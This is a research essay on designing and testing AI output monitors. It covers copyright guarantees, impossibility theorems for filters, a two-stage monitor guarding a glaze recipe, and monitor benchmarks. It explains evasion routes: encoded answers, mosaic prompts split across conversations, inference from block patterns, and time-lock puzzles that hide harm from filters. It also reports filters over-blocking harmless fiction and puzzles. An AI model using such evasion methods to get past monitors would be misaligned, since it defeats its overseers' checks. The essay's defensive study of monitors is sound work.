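Cohen's alternative is to protect only blameless users. It is based on the idea of a clean room, like the one in which Altai's programmers rewrote OSCAR without seeing the stolen code. A user is blameless if, using a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it, their chance of producing something substantially similar to an excluded work would be at most β. A training method is "clean" if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ.

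Differential privacy can provide this. It adds randomness to training so that including or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. Suppose the training data contain material from *N* protected works, and at most one item derives from each. Removing a work then changes the user's risk of copying it by at most that factor, and adding up the risks for all *N* works gives

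κ ≈ e^ε × β × *N*.

With ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000, the real risk could be about 30 million times β. Cohen gives the example of someone writing a wedding speech who accepts a one-in-ten risk. By this formula, that writer's β would have to be about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's own figure is more lenient, at one in a million.) Cohen conjectures that a careful user could get β down to between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the wedding speech needs a β near the bottom of that range. A novelist who wanted κ to be one in a billion would need a β far below it.

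The condition on the training data is also hard to meet. A well-known story appears on the web in reprints, quotations and fan fiction, and the developer would have to find all of them and remove all but one. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest. It doesn't help the potter, whose monitor has to stop people who are trying to get the secret.

### A guarantee that runs out on long answers

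Anchored decoding, developed by He and colleagues, is a practical method based on near access-freeness. At each token, it mixes the probabilities of a strong model with those of a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The user sets a budget for how far the mixture may move from the safe model, and limits at each token together bound the movement over the whole answer. On passages from 16 novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one. The tests measured only verbatim and near-verbatim copying.

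Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, accepts the accounting but asks what the budget guarantees. A safe model gives any protected passage some small probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the passage's surprisal. If the budget is at least as large as the surprisal, a model could stay within budget and still produce the passage every time.

The median surprisal for 50 tokens of a protected novel was about 160 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At the setting He and colleagues used, 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats. This budget was too large to give a guarantee for any of the 758 passages Vijayavallabh tested. The measured reduction in copying still stands as an experimental result, but it does not follow from the theorem.

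If the safe model writes several drafts and a program picks one, there is a fixed limit on how much the choice can raise the probability of any kind of output. With 64 drafts, no kind of output can become more than 64 times as likely as in a single draft, however long it is, because the program can pick only from texts the safe model wrote. In tests with a carefully checked safe model, this method produced no near-verbatim copies, even when the program was designed to look for them.

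Selecting an answer from the safe model's drafts can never give a better answer than the best draft. Generating the drafts also took about 22 times as much computing as anchored decoding on the same kind of server, and selection gave worse results when both methods had the same amount of computing.

### Access and similarity as two games

In *The Access–Similarity Lens* (2026), Saha, Huang and colleagues examine the model itself, reasoning that a model that stores a work's protected expression may be a copy of that work. They turn the two things a copyright owner must prove into games between a plaintiff and a defendant.

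In the access game, the defendant flips a coin to decide whether to include the protected material in the training data. The plaintiff examines the resulting model and guesses whether the material was included. The defendant's guarantee has two numbers. For example, the defendant might guarantee that any test that wrongly accuses at most 1% of models trained without the material will catch at most 5% of models trained with it.

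In the similarity game, the plaintiff starts with some knowledge of a work, such as a description, and tries to reconstruct the work from the model. The plaintiff wins if the result is within a chosen distance of the original. The guarantee is a limit on the plaintiff's chance of winning.

An outsider can check both promises, which is an advantage over the earlier definitions. If a plaintiff finds a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models but correctly flags 40% of the others, the promise in the example is false. Failing to find such a test is much weaker evidence that the promise is true, because one may still exist.

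Differential privacy limits success in both games. If someone without the model could reconstruct the work with probability *g*, then someone with the model succeeds with probability at most about e^ε × *g*, plus a small allowance for rare failures. With ε = 5 and *g* at one in a million, that limit is about 0.015%. By contrast, Saha and colleagues proved that for every fixed *k* above zero, some near access-free model lets the plaintiff win both games almost every time.

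Their experiments support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on mathematical abstracts and story prompts, and an image model on captioned pictures. They tested a filter, based on the work of Vyas and colleagues, that rejects outputs that are much more likely under the full model than under a model trained on half the data. The filter barely reduced the success of either attack, but differential privacy reduced it substantially. At the strictest privacy setting, an AI judge's fluency score for the stories fell from 3.86 to 3.58.

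Under the framework, someone still has to choose the distance that determines what counts as similar. For text, Saha and colleagues used ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares embeddings. Such scores have the weaknesses seen in the controlled tests. An output monitor can help a defendant only if the plaintiff has to work from the model's outputs and may not inspect its internal numbers.

### Why no program can recognise every forbidden meaning

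Proofs about filters concern whether any program could enforce a given written policy. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering text by meaning is an undecidable problem, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

The first argument applies Rice's theorem to models that write code. Under the theorem, if a rule forbids some kinds of program behaviour and allows others, no program can read arbitrary code and always decide whether it breaks that rule.

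The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever do some forbidden thing. For any program, we could write a second program that runs the first to the end and then does the forbidden thing. The second program does the forbidden thing only if the first one finishes. The filter could then tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

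The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it therefore does not strictly apply to real computers, but point out that detecting malicious software is very hard in practice.

Their second theorem does apply to outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that a user specifies.
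- The filter does not know which codes the user can reverse.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original, if the reader can decode it.

Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. The filter cannot rule out that the user knows this code, so it must forbid the permitted text too. A consistent filter must therefore forbid everything or nothing.

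The argument is valid, but its assumptions are very strong. Someone who already has the glaze instruction can easily define a code that turns it into a particular sentence about ducks, but that person doesn't need the chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually need a general code that works without knowing the answer. Such a code often produces strange-looking text, and a monitor that reads the whole exchange may detect the user's request for the code. An operator could also block text that the monitor cannot read, though this would cause some false alarms.

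### Permitted answers that add up

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user collects several permitted answers and combines them into something forbidden. Officials deal with the same problem when they classify by compilation. The argument applies even to a filter that judges every individual output correctly, and it doesn't depend on unlimited computing power or secret codes.

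This result is more a consequence of judging each output separately, as with the glaze instruction split over two answers, than a theorem about programs. A monitor that records earlier answers still cannot account for what the user learned elsewhere.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. The published version, *Position* (2024), adds a first attempt at "syntactic censorship", which restricts the form of the text instead of judging its meaning. At its strictest, this allows the system to return only outputs approved in advance. That could suit a museum guide that answers from a fixed set of texts, but would hardly suit a general chatbot.

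### Which policies a monitor can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that could produce any finite text. They show that a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text breaks it.

A perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given output violates it. Such a program can serve as the filter, and a perfect filter is itself such a program. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain a perfect filter, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

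A ban on particular phrases is decidable, so a program can perfectly enforce MemFree's rule that no stored run of words may appear, although the rule does not cover paraphrases. Bans on all false statements of arithmetic and on all code that would perform a harmful action are undecidable.

Amer and colleagues point out that if outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table of verdicts. The theorem doesn't show how to build the table or estimate the resources this would take. They also prove that no filter can always recognise messages that would lead a reader to do harm, but the proof assumes a reader who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

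The lighthouse story and the glaze instruction do not obviously lead to undecidable policies. The usual difficulty in such cases is that people disagree about what the policy covers, and theorems about computation cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Filters with limited time

A policy may be decidable but still take too long to check. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves two such limits, one for filters on requests and one for filters on outputs. Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a long series of steps to solve, and extra processors don't speed it up. Cryptographers have several candidates but no unconditional proof that any of them is secure.

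The first theorem concerns a filter that reads requests, runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is some model that responds harmfully to requests the filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. In outline, the proof hides the harmful part of a request in a puzzle that looks random and that only the model has time to solve. A filter that could tell the two kinds of request apart would break the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible in the time the filter has.

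The second theorem concerns outputs and holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. Here the puzzle is in the output, and only the measure of harm, which represents the output's eventual effects in the world, runs long enough to solve it.

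Both theorems show that some such model exists, so a regulator can't rely on one external filter to work for every model, including those it can't inspect. They are much weaker evidence that a company's filter for its own model will fail, because the model in the proof was designed to hide things.

Ball and colleagues also point out that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The second theorem is about outputs whose harm is hard to assess, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. A plain statement of the glaze temperature and time is not hard to assess.

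They conclude that external filters cannot make AI systems safe, that auditors need access to models' internal workings, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, made the broader claim that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The call for access follows fairly naturally from the theorems. The spending rule goes beyond them, since they don't establish how much computing a filter needs for any existing model. Anthropic's probe, which adds very little computing, is outside the theorems' scope because it reads Claude's internal states.

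### From worst cases to error rates

All these limits concern the worst case. They rule out a guarantee that a filter will never fail, but a filter can fail on infinitely many texts and still be right almost every time if those texts rarely occur.

Amer and colleagues prove that a filter can have a low average error even when the policy it enforces is undecidable. Some finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of what the model will write. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on this list lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of outputs. Nobody could compile such a list for a chatbot, because its long answers rarely repeat, so the proof shows only that low error is possible.

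Attackers raise the rate of leaks because they look for texts on which the filter fails. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time, attackers get forbidden content out once in 200,000 uses on average. That is five leaks a day on a service with a million daily uses, even if the filter never errs on ordinary traffic.

Experiments with attackers can estimate such rates. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters on a range of models with prompts meant to elicit harmful content. Giving the filter more compute reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but it levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This agrees with the theorems but does not confirm them, since ordinary weaknesses in the filters could produce the same plateau.

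The proofs do not contradict most of the claims made by people who build safety classifiers. The trials of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, measured how often testers got past them, which is different from guaranteeing that nobody could. Those classifiers also cover a narrow subject, and the theorems do not rule out filtering it by blocking some harmless chemistry questions as well.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy set a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never reveal something. They also recommend that the policy name who reviews the mistakes. They add that wrongly blocking an answer can do harm too, for example by withholding a warning.

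A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule about actions exactly. If it sees every email an AI agent tries to send and can block any of them, it can perfectly enforce a ban on emailing outsiders. But if the workshop wants its agent to write to customers without revealing the glaze, the monitor must again judge the text of each email.

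## Assembling a monitor and testing it

No method described so far can reliably recognise a reworded secret while using little enough compute to run on every output. A practical monitor therefore runs several methods in sequence, starting with the fastest. The design below guards the glaze instruction, "Hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes", and could guard the lighthouse story with different rules.

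### From output to decision

1. The workshop writes the secret down as separate elements. Suppose its tests show that the glaze still works between 880 and 920 Celsius and between 35 and 45 minutes. The elements are a temperature in that range and a time in that range. The rule forbids any output that gives both for this glaze, even to deny them.
2. A fast first check looks for candidates. It converts every temperature and time in the output to Celsius and minutes, and forwards the output if both are in range. It also forwards any passage whose embedding is fairly close to a stored rewording, and any answer to a request about firing the glaze. Everything else goes straight to the user.
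3. An LLM judge reads each forwarded output together with the user's request. For each element it answers "stated", "implied", "absent" or "cannot tell", and quotes the words that support its answer.
4. A program removes whatever the rule permits, such as a textbook's schedule for another glaze.
5. The program blocks the output if both elements remain, passes it if either is absent, and otherwise sends it to a person.

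| Output | First check | Judge on temperature and time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the furnace at 1,652 Fahrenheit for two-thirds of an hour." | Forwards it | Stated, stated | Block |
| "Never hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes." | Forwards it | Stated, stated | Block |
| "Ten right angles hot, for as many minutes as Noah had days of rain." | Forwards it if the user asked about firing | Implied, implied | Block, if forwarded |
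| A textbook's schedule for another glaze, with the same figures | Forwards it | Stated, stated | Pass, as permitted |
| "Use the usual heat, for forty minutes." | Forwards it if the user asked about firing | Cannot tell, stated | Person |
| "He fires it fairly hot, for under an hour." | Forwards it if the user asked about firing | Absent, absent | Pass |

The exceptions depend on the policy. For the lighthouse story, the operator would remove stock elements before the comparison, as Walker requires courts to do, and might permit short quotations in a review. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image monitors, includes a policy that blocks violence in films and games but permits real violence in news and historical records. The glaze rule needs very few exceptions, because a news report with both figures would still give a rival the recipe.

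Asking the judge about one element at a time should also help it follow the written rule more closely. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that relied on broad ideas of safety instead of the criterion in their instructions and blocked requests that the criterion allowed.

A judge can answer "cannot tell" because it lacks evidence or because the policy is unclear. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had their judge label which reason applied. They send cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and use the others to improve the policy.

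### The arithmetic of rare events

As an illustration, suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 400 are forbidden. The first check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the judge has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Judge alone | First check, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge reads | 1,000,000 | 10,356 |
| Forbidden outputs caught | 320 | 288 |
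| Permitted outputs flagged | 49,980 | About 500 |
| Precision | 0.6% | About 37% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |

The first check forwards 360 forbidden outputs and 9,996 permitted ones. The judge then flags 80% of the forbidden outputs (288) and 5% of the permitted ones (about 500). Compared with running the judge on every output, this arrangement misses 32 more forbidden outputs but avoids more than 49,000 false alarms, and the judge processes only about 1% as much text.

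A monitor's precision depends on how many times more likely it is to flag a forbidden output than a permitted one. The ratio is 90 for the first check (90% divided by 1%) and 16 for the judge. Together they multiply the odds that a flagged output is forbidden by 1,440, from about 1 in 2,500 to about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%.

Precision is often low when the target is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for false citations in academic papers. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

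Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two stages make independent errors. This is optimistic, because the permitted texts that the first check forwards, about kilns and firing times, are also the ones the judge is most likely to get wrong. If the judge repeated the first check's mistake on 30% of them and flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 3,350 false alarms instead of 500, and precision would fall to 8%. Shared misses would instead raise the combined recall, from 72% to 80% if the judge would also have missed all 40 forbidden outputs that the first check misses.

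*Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends using a different kind of second stage. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared failures. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed with a kappa of 0.60, while Llama Guard agreed less with either of them. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard may have agreed partly because both were right. In the glaze monitor, a program that converts units and a model that reads sentences should make fairly different mistakes.

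The first check also limits the recall of the whole system, especially on forms of content that nobody anticipated. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with attacks on websites. On a type of attack absent from the training data, a slower model alone escalated 99% of cases. When a first stage forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to that model, the figure dropped to 79% if the first stage was a small language model and 19% if it was based on n-grams. The glaze monitor therefore needs a first check that forwards too much rather than too little.

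### Setting thresholds from costs

Let *p* be the probability that an output is forbidden. The expected loss is *p* times the loss from a leak if the monitor passes the output, and (1 − *p*) times the loss from a wrong block if it blocks the output. If reviewers are always right, the only loss from sending the output to a person is the reviewer's time.

Suppose a leak costs $200 on average, a wrong block $5 and a review $2. Passing an output is then cheapest when *p* is below 2/200, or 1%, and blocking it is cheapest when *p* is above 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Anything in between should go to a person. In the example above, 37% of the outputs that the judge flags are forbidden, so people should review them. Of the outputs it clears, 0.75% (72 in 9,568) are forbidden, so those can pass.

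If a leak cost $1,000, the limit for passing would fall to 0.2%. People would then have to read everything the first check forwards, so the judge would save them no work. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it accepted many false positives from Claude Fable 5's original biology block because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

Bachar and colleagues applied a cost rule to content moderation. A small model predicts whether the judge's verdict is correct from the judge's stated confidence and the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. If the prediction is below a threshold, a person decides. They estimated the cost of a review from wages and the cost of an error from lost customers. A review came out at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. They then tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost.

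The formula seems to count some savings twice. It adds a cost when the system lets an error through and subtracts the same amount when a person catches one. With accurate probabilities, it would recommend a review whenever the chance of error exceeded 32%, but a review costs less than the expected cost of an error only above 64%. An operator who used the formula would pay for too many reviews.

All these rules need accurate probabilities, and language models tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, but adjusting each model's probabilities with a single number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

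A judge's score also needs to be corrected for the base rate of forbidden outputs. If a score implies a 90% probability that an output is forbidden on a test set where half the outputs are forbidden, the same score implies only about 24% for outputs that pass through the glaze monitor's first check, and 0.4% for unfiltered traffic.

The choice of model can also depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 400 outputs in a million were harmful, Qwen would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 480 times as bad as a false alarm.

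### Keeping a record across answers

A classifier that reads the whole exchange can detect when one conversation contains both the temperature and the time, but it misses the combination if the user asks for the time in a new conversation three days later.

The monitor therefore needs a record of which elements each user has received. If the chatbot says on Monday that the kiln should be at 900 Celsius, the monitor adds the temperature to that user's record. On Thursday the chatbot drafts an answer that includes the time. The monitor checks the draft together with the record and blocks it because the two would complete the set. It doesn't add the time to the record, because the user never received it.

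Errors build up in such a record. If the judge wrongly records an element in 1% of answers, a user with 100 answers has a 63% chance of at least one false entry. The record should therefore include the passage that caused each entry, so that the judge can read the relevant passages together before the monitor blocks anything. These passages contain some of what users discuss, so the operator also needs rules on how long to keep them and who may read them.

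Blocking an output can reveal the secret. If a user already knows the temperature and the monitor allows "thirty minutes" and "fifty minutes" but blocks "forty minutes", the user can infer that forty minutes is correct. Once the temperature has been revealed, the monitor should block every specific firing time for this glaze, right or wrong.

Memory can also reduce false alarms within a single answer. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that monitors judging a text as the model writes it often block sensitive but harmless content, because they lack the full context. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a monitor that carried information forward from earlier tokens blocked fewer harmless answers than the version that did not.

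### How current systems compare

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 supervision systems from 17 developers. It tested 23 of them as output monitors on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, each with the request that led to it. Some were specialised safety classifiers, and others were general language models given a one-line instruction to classify the text. The table shows eight of them.

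| System | Type | Recall | False positives | Seconds per output | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
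| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |

The top five did not differ significantly in recall, so speed, cost and false alarms are better reasons to choose between them. On content moderation as a whole, the specialised systems had a median speed about five times that of the general ones. Processing many outputs at once cut Qwen3Guard's cost from about 9 cents to 1 cent per thousand outputs.

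Even with no false alarms on 300 harmless answers, a monitor's true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard would raise about 13,000 false alarms in the example with 400 forbidden outputs in a million, and its precision would be about 3%.

The harmless answers were also plainly harmless. In a separate test of jailbreak detection, which looks for attempts to trick a model, Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the form of typical attacks. Specialised detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of these requests, and general models a median of 14.2%. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9%. General models therefore seem better at telling suspicious form from harmful content, as a monitor for reworded content must.

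BELLS-O did not cover attacks spread over several turns or traffic from a real service. *PGuard* does report results for real harmless traffic. Its versions intercepted 2.3% to 2.8% of text answers on average, which would be at least 23,000 wrong blocks per million answers.

### Fiction, history and safety advice

Monitors tend to wrongly block particular kinds of text. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, gave 25 language models 600 harmless puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from answering 585 of them. It recovered nearly all the facts in the 14 puzzles it answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no blocks.

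Refusals also depended on the form of the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles stated in formal notation but answered some of those written as prose. These blocks happened before the models could answer, so they are evidence about request filters. An output monitor with similar rules might make the same mistakes when checking a story.

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, had a similar problem. Four of its harmless prompts to Claude Fable 5 came back labelled "violative cyber content", and retrying them did not help.

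A monitor could wrongly flag works of history and journalism because they quote the material they describe, such as propaganda. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the harmless tweets that a classifier rated most hateful. Many were offensive without attacking a protected group, and most of the others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it.

Models do discuss some sensitive literature, however. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests with 400 books. People had tried to remove half of the books, including *Beloved* and *1984*, from US libraries or schools. The models declined to discuss those books in only 0.07% of cases, but added more warnings.

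Science and safety questions often need exact figures, which makes their answers look like instructions. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) asked several assistants harmless questions that required numbers such as temperatures and volumes. ChatGPT failed on more than half of them. Its pictures were often right while the text beside them lacked the details, which suggests that a filter removed those details after the model had written them.

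Wrongly blocking a response about suicide can be dangerous. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention self-harm are usually expressing distress rather than asking for a method. A monitor should therefore withhold the method without cutting off the conversation, for example by replacing the answer with a supportive one.

### How much human review can correct

People can only correct the outputs they see. In Hu's test, if the least confident half of the verdicts went to people, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining half would be 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on the full set. OLMo-2-7B would still be wrong on 24.7% of its remaining half, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Hu did not measure how often the reviewers would be right.

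Review also takes time. If two people each spent a minute on every flag, the 788 flags from the two-stage monitor would take about 26 hours of work, and the 50,300 from the judge alone would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Appeals give some evidence about wrong blocks without extra sampling. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, however few people appeal. In their hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 removals. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target of 3%. It could have met the target only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

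A low number of appeals does not prove that a monitor's blocks are correct, because many people never appeal and the second reviewer may misread the policy in the same way as the first. Users also need to know that a block happened before they can appeal it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for a safeguard on AI-development work in Fable 5 and decided to make it visible to users.

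### A test protocol

1. Write the test in matched sets. Each forbidden text needs a permitted partner with similar wording, length and subject, and a reworded version that is still forbidden, as in Frias's matched pairs. For the glaze, include invented schedules, other glazes and safety warnings about kilns, as well as answers that reveal the secret only together.
2. Have people who did not write the training data or the judge's instructions write the test. *Bloom* (2025), which describes a health-coaching chatbot, used 100 examples from ten outside researchers to test its safety filters, separately from the 400 its own team had assembled. Machine-written tests have a similar weakness. A Mistral model scored 97% on an early version of BELLS-O, whose artificial examples came from another Mistral model, and 94% after a different model had paraphrased them.
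3. Keep the permitted texts that the monitor flags. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a study that reported a false-positive rate of at most 0.4% on ordinary images, after its authors had excluded images that the monitor under test considered unsafe.
4. Test each stage separately and then the whole sequence, since the stages may share errors.
5. Calculate precision for several plausible base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how far off a direct transfer can be. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two collections where its target was common, but only 18.3% on one where the target made up about a tenth. A calculation that used the base rate predicted 17.7%.
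6. Run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, and have people label what it flags. This measures precision directly.

Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* permitted texts, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 texts.

Live traffic is much less useful for measuring recall. In the two-stage example, only 112 of the 999,212 outputs that the monitor passes are forbidden, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about one. The operator should instead insert known leaks into the test traffic, including riddles and answers split over several days, and count how many the whole system catches.
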